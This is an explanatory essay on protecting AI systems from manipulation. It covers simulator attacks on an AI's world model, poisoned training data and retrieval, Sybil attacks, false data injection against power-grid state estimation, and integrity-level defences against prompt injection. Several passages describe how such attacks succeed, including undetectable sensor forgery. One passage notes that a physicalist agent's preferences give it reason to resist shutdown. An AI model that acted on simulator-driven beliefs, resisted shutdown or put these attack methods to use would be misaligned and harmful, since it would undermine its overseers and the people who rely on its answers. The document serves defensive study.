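An agent that acts on the universal prior can go badly wrong even without manipulators. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses such a prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that someone who chooses the prior's programming language can make AIXI follow almost any policy for as long as it expects that policy to bring more than some small amount of reward.

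Someone who designs the prior can make an agent follow a policy such as "never leave the room". For every possible world, they add an altered version that is identical as long as the agent stays in the room but gives it no reward ever again once it leaves. They then choose the language so that the altered versions have short descriptions and together receive 99 percent of the weight. If the highest possible reward is 1, leaving the room is worth at most 0.01 to the agent, so it will stay as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 there.

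The agent can't learn that the threat is empty, because each world and its altered version produce the same observations as long as the agent stays. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds remain 99 to 1. The prior is still universal, since every computable world keeps some weight, and the error bound still holds. Because the agent never leaves the room, it may predict everything that happens there perfectly while remaining wrong about what would happen if it left.

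Leike and Hutter built this prior deliberately, and a programmer who picked an ordinary language would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. But the theorem means that one can't trust a prior merely because it is universal. Putting 99 percent of the weight on the threats penalizes the true explanation by less than 7 bits. That has a negligible effect on the error bound, but it is enough to determine everything the agent does.

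## What could protect an AI from attacks through its own world model?

An AI fooled by a distant simulator first thinks about minds it has never observed, then concludes that one of them probably produces its observations, and finally acts on what it supposes that mind wants. A defence could stop it at any of these stages. Researchers have proposed several defences, mostly in online posts and comments, and support them with arguments and a few theorems but no experiments on the attack itself.

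### Keeping distant minds out of its thoughts

On Arbital, Yudkowsky advises designing the first powerful AI so that "it just does not think about aliens, period". This stops the attack at the first stage, because simulators can't influence an AI that never considers them. He means this advice for AIs with limited tasks, and he knows of no such task that requires thinking about distant superintelligences.

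The drawback is a deliberate gap in the AI's reasoning. An AI working on astronomy might naturally consider why humans have seen no sign of alien life, and one trying to predict its observations has a practical reason to consider what causes them. Designers would have to block these questions without damaging related reasoning. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests training an AI to avoid rethinking its whole picture of the world because of arguments about simulations. The commenter thinks this might be enough for an AI that helps build safer successors, though perhaps not for a superintelligence. Kosoy can imagine such training but doesn't expect it to be easy.

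Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the concern is remote. In his view, an imagined superintelligence could be a problem only if AI research were so slow that speculating about aliens became the best way to build a powerful AI. He considered it more important to make sure that an AI judges its own robustness correctly, which developers must do in any case. He added that raising strange concerns on weak grounds could lead researchers to dismiss the serious ones.

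Yudkowsky answered that he was describing a different case, in which an AI has great computing power but its goals keep it from using most of it. A hostile process inside the AI could be smaller than the AI and still dangerous, because nothing would restrain the process.

### Goals tied to direct inputs

Simulators exploit a helpful AI's need to infer who is typing its instructions. A designer could tie part of the AI's behaviour to the input itself, for example with a switch that makes the AI stop whenever a signal arrives on a certain wire. Simulators might change what the AI believes about who pressed the switch, but they can't prevent a person in the real world from pressing it. The switch blocks the last stage of the attack because the AI stops regardless of what it believes.

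The protection covers only signals that have already arrived. An AI that tries to bring about future signals has to predict them, and its predictions depend on who it thinks controls its world. Matolcsi's oracle had to predict only whether it would observe the President's approval, and it still recommended surrender. Similarly, an AI trying to make an approval light turn green may conclude that this happens only for AIs that serve the simulators. A stop switch is therefore safer against this attack than a reward button.

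Direct inputs also make poor goals. An AI can't tell from a signal alone who sent it, so an intruder with access to the wire could control the AI, and an AI that wants the signal has a reason to seize the wire. People usually want an AI to care about what they meant, which it can only infer. Yudkowsky therefore only advises caution about designs in which a false belief could cause a catastrophe and no check depends on a direct input.

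### Penalising slow programs or randomising the prior

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses two ways to change which explanations an AI favours. The *speed prior* penalises running time as well as length. A program p that runs for t steps gets a weight of roughly

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

The penalty counts against manipulators, whose programs have to run whole universes, but it grows so slowly that it matters only when the two explanations are close in length. A program that runs for 10⁶⁰ steps is penalized by only about 200 bits. In the invented comparison in the previous section, the manipulating explanation was 9,700 bits shorter than the physical one, so it would still win even if the physical one had no penalty.

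Harsher penalties cause other problems. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, which memorises its training data and can't handle new inputs. His other example is a model that learns how spheres bounce inside a box. If spheres mostly hit their neighbours during training, the fastest model checks only for collisions between neighbours, and it fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem. Hubinger adds that the known laws of physics are short but very slow to compute, so a preference for speed may be a poor fit for them.

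His main objection concerns programs that search for other programs. The fastest search usually finds a program that is easy to reach rather than the fastest one, and simple programs tend to be the easiest to reach. A predictor chosen for its speed might therefore contain a search that favours simplicity, which would bring back the preference that the speed prior was supposed to weaken. Hubinger still expects some preference for speed to make AI safer overall, though possibly less capable. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, is more optimistic about mixing the two preferences and questions one of Hubinger's proofs.

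Hubinger and his critic are mainly concerned with trained models that develop their own goals. The speed prior has a further weakness against simulators in other universes. If Kosoy is right that an AI can reason about such simulators in general terms without running their universe, the penalty for running it never applies.

The other proposal is to choose the prior's programming language at random, using some very precise detail of history. Xu estimates that manipulators gain 20 to 30 bits by choosing targets whose language suits them, and they lose this gain if they can't predict the language. They still keep any advantage from making their observations easy to locate. The proposal also assumes that simulating precise history takes a lot of computation in every universe, and that civilisations in different universes can't coordinate to cover all the languages between them. The user has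 to accept whatever language comes up, and a badly suited one would lengthen the true explanation and slow learning.

### A world with no special viewpoint

Kosoy's own remedy is to do without bridge rules, because manipulators can make theirs shorter than the one the true hypothesis needs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes an agent whose hypotheses cover the physical world, the outputs of computer programs and the connections between the two. The agent knows its own source code and infers whether the universe runs that program, and on what inputs, instead of trying to identify which sensor in the universe is its own.

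To answer that, Kosoy and Appel define an operation called the *bridge transform*. Roughly speaking, a world runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and the agent doesn't know which. According to one hypothesis, a lamp responds to the answer with these probabilities:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
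| If the answer is yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the answer is no | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Common to both | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.3, which is how much of the lamp's behaviour could occur without anything computing the answer. The other 0.7 depends on the answer, so the probability that this world runs the program is at least 70 percent. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, the agent could draw no conclusion, because a closer look might still reveal a difference. The transform can therefore show that a world runs a program but can never rule it out.

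Suppose the program is now the agent itself, and its input is the sight of a red room. If what happens in a world depends on what the agent does after seeing it, that world contains the agent and has shown it a red room, so the hypothesis needs no extra bits to specify where the agent is. A world that simulates the agent also passes this test, so Kosoy and Appel accept that the attack is still possible. But they argue that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, so the agent could protect itself through some form of consensus, such as acting only when all its plausible hypotheses support the action.

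In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains why the agent needs to use sets of probabilities and assume the worst case in each set, rather than use single probabilities. Asking whether the world depends on a program's answer makes sense only if the agent leaves that answer completely open. With single probabilities, the transform would count almost every program as running.

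Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform exists for any hypothesis with finitely many states and programs, and that a more detailed hypothesis never reveals less about which programs are running. They also proved that in a world with a clean boundary between the agent and its surroundings, their agent judges its options as an ordinary agent would, as long as nothing else in that world simulates it. They did not prove that it resists manipulators, nor did they prove a bound on its regret, which would show that it learns to act well. In a review a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems.

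Related work without the physicalist part has gone further. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites 2025 and 2026 papers by Kosoy on learning with sets of probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that agents that learn this way have an advantage.

Kosoy and Appel's *monotonicity principle* also puts a rather strange limit on the physicalist agent's preferences. The agent can never consider it worse for the universe to run more programs. An agent that can see only a red room or a green room may prefer green, but it has to rate seeing both at least as highly as seeing either one, and seeing either one at least as highly as seeing nothing. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and an extra copy of itself can never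 be bad. People can easily imagine lives worse than no life at all, and Kosoy's review calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel hope the conflict would seldom matter in practice, because an AI that had to choose between destroying everything and something worse would already be in a disaster.

Any remedy that changes an AI's hypotheses may also be impractical. The commenter who suggested training an AI to avoid certain thoughts doubts that programmers will have such fine control over what a future AI considers. Kosoy replied that programmers control hypotheses by writing code that works well for some and not for others. That reply is less convincing for today's language models, because their developers leave most of what the model represents to training.

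### Universal agents that model themselves

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also drop the assumption that the agent is outside its environment, but keep a universal prior. They compare the usual AIXI agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. They study a version that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world in which each observation repeats the last action. A standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1 lets it eventually learn any deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose the actions that prevent it from learning.

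In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues designed agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. They showed that several such agents can predict one another consistently because each agent's hypotheses include the universe they actually share. The researchers wanted to explain cooperation, not prevent manipulation.

These agents still predict their own streams of actions and observations, and they still favour simple universes. A universe that reproduces such a stream at a conspicuous place therefore seems to keep its advantage. Christiano suspected that replacing the universal prior with a *reflective oracle*, the mathematical device that lets these agents reason about others as powerful as themselves, would leave "an identical problem".

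### Refusing threats

Another approach is to change how the AI acts on its beliefs, rather than the beliefs themselves. Arbital's list of dangers includes blackmail, in which an AI imagines a distant mind that will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals. If an AI always refused such demands, nobody would gain by making them. A simulator that foresaw the refusal would have no reason to simulate the AI, and an AI that understood this would have less reason to think it was in a simulation.

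The refusal would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that controlling the AI is worth a trillion times what the simulations cost. Even if the AI has only a one-in-a-billion chance of giving in, the attempt is worth 1,000 times its cost on average. The AI also has to distinguish threats from fair offers and ordinary warnings, or it would be useless in any negotiation. And if a simulator makes a threat anyway and carries it out, refusing leads to the threatened harm.

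A more basic objection is that every choice depends on beliefs, so refusing threats protects an AI against false orders but not against false information. Nobody threatens Matolcsi's oracle, which gives harmful advice only because of what it predicts. A helpful AI that thinks its programmers are characters in a simulation will try to do what those characters want, and it won't see any threat to refuse.

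One answer is for the AI to assume that its world is real, work out what its programmers would want in that case, and do that. It then doesn't need to decide whether it is in a simulation. It still needs beliefs, but simulators can't affect the ones it uses. However, someone would have to define precisely which hypotheses the AI should set aside as simulations, and it isn't clear how.

### Weighing the stakes

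Matolcsi's proposal in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* doesn't require a filter. The AI keeps every hypothesis but multiplies its probability by how much the decision would matter if that hypothesis were true. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, but its decision matters 10,000 times as much if it isn't. The two cases then get these weights:

real: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

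simulated: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The real case counts about 101 times as much as the simulated one, even though the AI thinks it very unlikely. With these weights, war scores about 94.5 percent and surrender 10.4 percent, close to the real President's views. The oracle in the earlier example, which was also 99 percent sure it was in a simulation, slightly preferred surrender.

Matolcsi says he bets this way himself. He thinks there is a decent chance he is in a short simulation that will end with a thank-you message in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing it, because the money would be worthless once the simulation ended.

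Simulators could respond by running more copies. With a million copies for each original, the simulated case would outweigh the real one by about 100 to 1. They could also raise the stakes by running very large simulations or offering rewards in their own universe. Matolcsi replies that, as a first approximation, decisions made in an outer universe large enough to do this would matter even more than those in its simulations, so real decisions should still matter most overall.

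The weighting works only if the AI already knows what matters. An AI that cares only about its own rewards may value a simulated reward as much as a real one. The problem is more serious for an AI that is still learning what people value. Simulators could fill its world with beings that look human but want whatever the simulators want, and the AI might mistake those wants for the values it is supposed to learn. In the discussion below *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano favours judging actions by their consequences but accepts that an AI that learns its goals from a human in this way seems vulnerable again.

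Infinite universes cause further trouble because the totals on both sides may be infinite. One common solution gives more weight to moments with shorter descriptions. But simulators could then gain influence by using conspicuous places, as they do with the universal prior.

Anthropic's simpler rule is that an AI should act as if its actions have real consequences, which in effect gives no weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation. The AI then doesn't have to estimate how many simulators exist or what they offer, but it still has to know which real consequences are good.

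### Pausing when motives conflict

In Kosoy's story of the being in the chalk circle, the being wants to help whoever summoned it and decides that the simulators did. The commenter who proposed restricting an AI's thoughts replied that a being that had learned from examples would have several motives: to help the wizard in front of it, to help its summoner and to save the world. These motives normally lead to the same action. If a theory about simulators made them conflict, the AI could look for a plan that satisfied all of them, or stop and ask a human. The human's answer would come directly from the real world, and distant simulators couldn't change it.

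Kosoy objected that an AI that paused at every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored small conflicts, it would need a threshold, and a false hypothesis might be so much more probable than the true one that the AI would ignore the true one at any threshold. For instance, an AI might ignore hypotheses that are a billion times (about 30 bits) less likely than the most probable one. If the true hypothesis were 9,700 bits behind, as in the invented comparison, the AI would ignore it and wouldn't pause.

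Pausing therefore works only if something else brings the true hypothesis within range, and Kosoy thinks physicalism could do this by removing bridge rules. Christiano doubts that this is enough, because manipulators would still gain by concentrating on important decisions, and the true hypothesis would have to come within about 30 bits of the false one for a threshold to work. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules there is nothing left to explain except the laws of physics, and asked what a false hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. Kosoy also suspects that a physicalist AI and a physicalist human in the same universe would have to reach the same beliefs. If so, the AI couldn't accept a story about simulators that the human would be right to reject. Kosoy has neither proved this theorem nor stated it exactly.

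## How much protection do independent sources give?

An attacker who controls a web page or a thermometer is easier to contradict than a distant simulator, because the AI can consult other pages and thermometers. Suppose five thermometers in one room read 10, 11, 9, 10 and 1,000 degrees. The mean is 208, but the median (the middle reading once sorted) is 10. Whoever controls the fifth thermometer can set the mean to any number, but the median stays at 10 whatever that thermometer shows. An attacker with two thermometers could push the median only as far as the highest or lowest honest reading, while an attacker with three could set it to any number.

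### Why half is the limit

In statistics, *contamination* is the share of readings that don't come from the thing being measured. The *breakdown point* of a method is the smallest share of readings that someone must replace to push its answer as far off as they like. Replacing one reading is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n readings. The median's is about one half.

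Davies and Gather (2005) prove in *Breakdown and Groups* that a large class of methods can't do better, and one of their examples shows why. Three of its six readings are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other three are the same numbers with a large amount λ added. The true value could be near 1.5, with the high readings forged, or near 1.5 + λ, with the low ones forged. A method that has to return one answer returns the same one in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by about λ/2 or more, and the attacker can make λ as large as they like. This applies the earlier argument about two worlds that look the same to measurements. An attacker who controls more than half of the readings has an even greater advantage, because the forgeries then look like the honest majority.

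The attacker does have to coordinate the forgeries. If four honest thermometers read about 10 and six hostile ones show scattered numbers, a method that looks for the tightest cluster still finds the right answer. Davies and Gather point out that one may be able to find a few readings close to a straight line even when 99 percent of the data is noise. But an attacker could forge readings that lie along a second line instead of random noise.

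Knowing the possible range also helps, though less than the formal result suggests. If a room's temperature must be between 0 and 40 degrees, a method can limit its answers to that range. Nobody can then push its answer arbitrarily far, which technically gives the method a breakdown point of 1, but the answer can still be wrong by 40 degrees.

### Errors that more data won't remove

An attacker who controls less than half of the readings can still shift their median. Suppose honest readings follow a bell curve and the attacker makes all the hostile ones very high. If a tenth of the readings are hostile, the median rises by 0.14 standard deviations. At 40 percent it rises by about 1, and at 49 percent by about 2. Collecting more readings doesn't reduce these shifts if the hostile share stays the same.

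*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that no other method can remove this error. An attacker can add forgeries to two slightly different bell curves so that the results are identical, and the gap between the curves can be roughly proportional to the hostile share. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls this model of contamination "quite pessimistic" in practice for that reason. The model seems about right for a deliberate attacker, who has every reason to choose the most damaging forgeries.

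The problem is harder when a system estimates many quantities at once. Suppose each data point consists of 10,000 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1. An honest point typically lies about 100 units from the true average, because many small deviations add up (√10,000 = 100). An attacker with a tenth of the points can put them all 100 units away in the same direction. None of them is unusually far out, so a filter that checks points one at a time misses them, but together they move the average by 10 units. Taking the median of each number separately doesn't solve this, since an error of 0.14 in each of 10,000 numbers adds up to 14 units.

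A filter can still catch these points as a group, because they raise the variance of the data along the attacker's chosen direction to about 900 times what it should be. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues published efficient methods for this kind of problem. One of them finds such directions and removes the points responsible. The remaining error depends on the hostile share and no longer grows with the number of quantities. These methods require some knowledge of honest data, such as how widely it should spread, and the attacker can still use any forgery that fits that description.

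### Sensors that agree on a falsehood

Power grids show what happens when an attacker understands the check. A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it works out the rest from meter readings, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the unknown quantities, z lists the readings, and e lists the meters' ordinary errors. H is a table of the effect of each quantity on each reading. The centre chooses the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the *residual*, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. If the residual's length exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that a meter is faulty.

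In the simplest case, three meters read the same quantity, so H is a column of three 1s and the best estimate is the mean of their readings. Suppose the centre raises an alarm when the length of the residual is above 0.5.

| | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
| One meter shifted by 5 | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 | Yes |
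| All three shifted by 5 | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.14 | No |

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on any system of this form. Let c be the error the attacker wants to cause. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the true quantities had changed by c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

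(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The check tests whether the readings are consistent with one another, and the forged readings are just as consistent as the honest ones.

This attack doesn't require a majority of all the meters. Liu and colleagues simulated it on five standard test grids, and four compromised meters were enough in every one, even the largest, where four is less than 0.4 percent of the 1,122 meters. Each quantity in a grid affects only the meters near it, so an attacker who holds those meters controls all the evidence about that quantity. Causing a chosen error in one chosen quantity in the largest grid usually took about 10 meters and never more than 27.

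However, the attacker has to choose the meters well. With a random 30 percent of the meters in the largest grid, an undetectable attack was possible only about 60 percent of the time. The attacker also needs to know H, which Liu and colleagues say is generally hard to obtain, and needs access to the meters or their signals. They cite an online video that taught people to tamper with their household meters to cut their bills, and suggest that someone with access could tamper with the grid's own meters in the same way. Their simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow.

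### How many lying sensors can a system tolerate?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when a system can recover the truth even though q of its sensors report whatever an attacker likes. For any two states the system could be in, more than 2q sensors must be able to tell them apart at some point during the observations. In symbols, every non-zero difference d between two states must satisfy

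|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d)| > 2q

C describes how the sensors respond to the state, A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and T is the number of steps. The set supp(Cd) contains the sensors whose readings differ between the two states.

To see why the number is 2q, suppose that only four sensors can distinguish state 1 from state 2 and that the attacker controls two of them. If state 1 is true, the attacker can make those two report state 2, so the system receives two reports for each state. It would receive the same reports if state 2 were true and the attacker controlled the other two sensors, so it can't determine which pair is compromised.

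With three meters measuring the same quantity, the system can correct one false reading. If only four meters in a power grid respond to some quantity, the system can still correct only one. Two or three false readings would contradict the rest, revealing the attack but not the true value, and four would go undetected.

Watching for longer can help. One reading from a car's position sensors doesn't reveal its speed, but two readings do. The benefit stops growing once the number of steps equals the number of variables in the state, and q always stays below half the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that "almost all" systems reach that maximum, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers in A and C would. This provides limited reassurance, because engineers don't choose these numbers at random. The tables for power grids consist mostly of zeros, which is why four meters were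 enough for Liu and colleagues.

Finding the compromised sensors can take a lot of computing. The ideal method chooses the state that contradicts the fewest sensors, but no known method does this quickly for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimising the total size of the disagreements instead, which is much faster. For meters that all read one quantity, this gives the median. The faster method tolerates fewer compromised sensors in some systems, because a few sensors that respond very strongly can outweigh the rest. The exact result leaves out ordinary measurement noise and assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

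Independent sources don't protect equipment that an attacker can operate directly. Fawzi and colleagues mention an attack in January 2000 on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, where someone broke into the valve controllers and released about a million litres of sewage. They extend some of their results to false commands of this kind.

A single attacker can impersonate several sources, as happens in satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the signals of at least four satellites, and with more than four it can check whether the signals are consistent. One transmitter that imitates all the satellites can pass this check and still give the wrong position. A vehicle can compare this position with one calculated from its wheel sensors, which don't rely on radio. But if the wheel-based position drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, an attacker who shifts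 the false position gradually could hide an error of 100 metres after 10 kilometres.

### A short list instead of one answer

When most of the data is hostile, a method can still be useful if it may give more than one answer. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied methods that return a short list and guarantee that at least one entry is close to the truth. Suppose only 20 percent of the readings are honest. The attacker can use the other 80 percent to build at most four false clusters as large as the honest one, so a list of about five answers can cover every possibility. Hostile readings near the honest cluster are grouped into the same entry, but they are too close to bias it much.

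The guarantee weakens as the honest share α shrinks. If honest data has standard deviation σ, the best entry is within roughly σ/√α of the true mean, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. That is about 2.2σ when 20 percent of the data is honest and 10σ when 1 percent is.

A small amount of trusted data can then pick the right entry. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted readings needed to grow only logarithmically with the length of the list. If the five entries are far apart, one trusted reading may be enough. This suits an AI agent that finds conflicting reports and can make one phone call. However, choosing the right entry doesn't make that entry more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final answer was inaccurate even with trusted data, and studies how accurate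 such lists can be.

Without any trusted data, an AI that talks to the public has to present all five answers on the list on equal terms, even though the attacker may have invented up to four of them. Some chatbots presented Pravda stories this way, alongside true ones.

### Votes among separately trained models

A developer can limit the influence of poisoned training data by splitting the documents into, say, 100 shares and training a separate model on each. The system then returns whichever answer most of the models give. A planted document is in only one share, so it can change at most one model's answer.

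Suppose 70 models give one answer and 30 give another. Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 40 by two, so an attacker would need at least 20 planted documents to force a tie. The developer can therefore certify that 19 added documents could not have changed this answer, whatever their content. The certificate holds only if the rule for assigning a document to a share depends on that document alone. Otherwise, one extra document could move other documents into different shares and change several votes.

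This kind of certificate covers one answer to one question. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because the honest documents may also be wrong. It is also hard to scale to large language models. To certify an answer against 250 documents, the number used to plant a gibberish backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, the lead would have to be more than 500 votes. The developer would need at least 501 models. With exactly 501, each would be trained on about 0.2 percent of the text, and all of them would have to agree. Models trained on so little text would usually be much worse, and every model would have to answer every question.

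The certificate is very conservative because it is calculated as if one document were enough to corrupt a model. In that study, even 100 documents did not reliably corrupt one. If the same were true of each share, an attacker would need to plant many documents in most of the shares to win the vote. That would stop someone with a few hundred documents, but an operation like the Pravda network could probably plant many in every share.

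### Reading each document separately

Voting takes less computation with retrieved documents, because a single model can read them one at a time. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages together, so one hostile passage can affect how it reads the others.

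RobustRAG divides the passages into groups of one or more and has the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers in one of two ways:

- It counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps only the common ones, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again. If nine answers mention Mount Everest and one mentions Mount Fuji, Fuji drops out. Each answer counts once per keyword, however often it repeats the word.
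- It builds the final answer word by word, combining the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word when it reads each group. A probability can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1, so one hostile group out of ten can change the average by at most 0.1.

Both methods limit how much a passage can affect the result without detecting which passage is hostile. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can then prove that the answer stays correct whatever the hostile passages say and wherever they appear in the search results. The proof covers attackers who know everything about the system, including the question. This guarantee is stronger than testing against known attacks, since someone may later invent a better attack.

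On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly when nobody was attacking. Xiang and colleagues could certify 38 percent, which means they proved that those answers would stay correct under the attacks allowed in their main tests, where one passage in ten was hostile. An ordinary system answered 69 percent correctly and had no certified answers. RobustRAG's other correct answers, to 33 percent of the questions, had no such proof. Many of them would probably survive in practice, because two known kinds of attack that had succeeded more than 90 percent of the time succeeded only about 10 percent of the time against RobustRAG.

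The majority limit applies here too. Xiang and colleagues write that the task makes sense only when useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones. They expect this to usually hold on the web, because an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results from a trusted search engine. That is reasonable for well-covered subjects, such as the height of Mount Everest, but much less so for subjects that few honest sources cover.

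Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from more than one passage. If a user asks where the director of a film was born, one passage may name the director while another gives that person's birthplace. Larger groups make it more likely that the model sees both passages together, but they also mean fewer groups, so one hostile passage spoils a larger share of them. Counting also gives a careful correction the same weight as a careless rumour, so three outlets that repeat a mistake will outvote the one that checked.

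### When sources are cheap

All of these guarantees assume a limit on the number or share of hostile sources. They are useful only if an attacker must do more work to control each extra source. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of gaining control of each of three sensors. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker controls at least two sensors is about 0.03 percent. But if all three send their readings through one network, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of gaining control of it, the chance that the attacker controls at least two sensors' readings is at least 1 percent, more than 30 times as high. Formulas that count sensors give the same result in both cases.

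Online, an attacker may be able to create new sources instead of taking over existing ones. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks in which computers rely on other computers they know nothing about, for instance to store copies of a file. In a *Sybil attack*, one participant poses as many. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet.

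A system can test whether two identities belong to different participants by giving them a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 1,000 participants, which is a majority in a network with 900 honest members. The system must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test under one name after another, and create as many identities as it likes.

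Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from gaining many identities. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has ten identities can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can gain many identities if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 10,000 honest members, the attacker could present a different identity to each group of ten and get 1,000 identities admitted.

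*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem into about eleven approaches and found no general solution. The most common proposal was testing participants' resources, a method Douceur had already shown to be inadequate in practice.

This attack is easy on the web, because an AI that counts websites as independent sources doesn't test their resources, and anyone can register more domains. The experiments on copied news showed that removing duplicate text offers little protection against articles reworded by a language model.

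Counting owners instead of pages would help where an AI can find out who the owners are. Suppose ten retrieved pages come from ten domains and one company owns six of them. The company wins if each page gets a vote, but it would have only one vote out of five if a system like RobustRAG put its six pages in one group. But an attacker has a strong incentive to hide common ownership, so the AI needs evidence about ownership that the attacker can't easily forge.

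Some systems get such evidence from an authority without their designers realising it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. He warned that a change in how computers use addresses could unintentionally remove this protection. Digital signatures alone can show that two pages have the same signer, but not that they have different signers, because anyone can create 1,000 signing keys.

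## What do verified origins and limits on trust protect against?

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and an invoice for £4,800 arrives by email, apparently from a paper supplier. Before paying, the agent needs to check whether the supplier sent the invoice, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether the firm owes the money.

A digital signature can settle the first two questions. The supplier keeps a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact text of the invoice. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the invoice has changed. *Content credentials* use the same method for photographs, video and other media. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits.

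Neither method can show that the firm owes the money. The supplier might sign an invoice for paper it never delivered, a clerk might type the wrong amount, or a criminal might break into the supplier's billing system and change the account number before the system signs the invoice. All three invoices would pass the check. A delivery photo with valid credentials may likewise show a stack of empty boxes.

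Signatures still help because they make forged evidence much rarer. The snack shop's board minutes had a likelihood ratio of only 2 once forgery was likely. Suppose the board's secretary signs all minutes and the agent knows the secretary's public key. If no vote had taken place, someone would steal the private key and forge minutes only one time in a thousand, so the ratio rises to 500. But if the secretary would also sign false minutes one time in a hundred, the ratio falls below 50, and better cryptography can't raise it above 50.

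*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) describes this gap in hotel management software. Signed credentials list the hotels whose data each user may see, and the software checks the "syntax" of these claims, "not their truth". If an administrator grants access to the wrong hotel, the signature is still valid and the user sees that hotel's data. The developers also found a bug that made the software read digits from other scripts as ordinary digits, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

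### Integrity levels

An agent that can't tell whether information is true can still limit what the information may influence. In a 1977 report, Kenneth Biba proposed giving programs and data *integrity levels*, which rank how far one trusts them not to be false or corrupted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, restate his two rules for AI agents:

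- An agent that reads information from below its own level drops to that level.
- An agent may not change or authorise anything above its level.

The bill-paying agent starts at a high level because it has read only its user's request. When it reads the email, it drops to a low level and can no longer authorise a payment. If either rule were missing, the agent could still authorise payments after reading hostile text.

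These rules also stop the agent from paying legitimate invoices. They allow an exception called *endorsement*, in which a trusted party, such as the user, raises the trust level of a piece of information by vouching for it.

*Information-flow control* is less restrictive because it labels each piece of information separately. Anything the agent calculates from a labelled piece inherits the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses one label for integrity and another for confidentiality, where the confidentiality label limits who may see the information. FIDES can put untrusted text into a variable, a named container that the main model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. The text then doesn't lower the model's own integrity level.

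Someone has to assign the first labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues found that these systems almost always trust whatever the user types, even though the user may have pasted text from a hostile page. In the released version of FIDES, information that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted.

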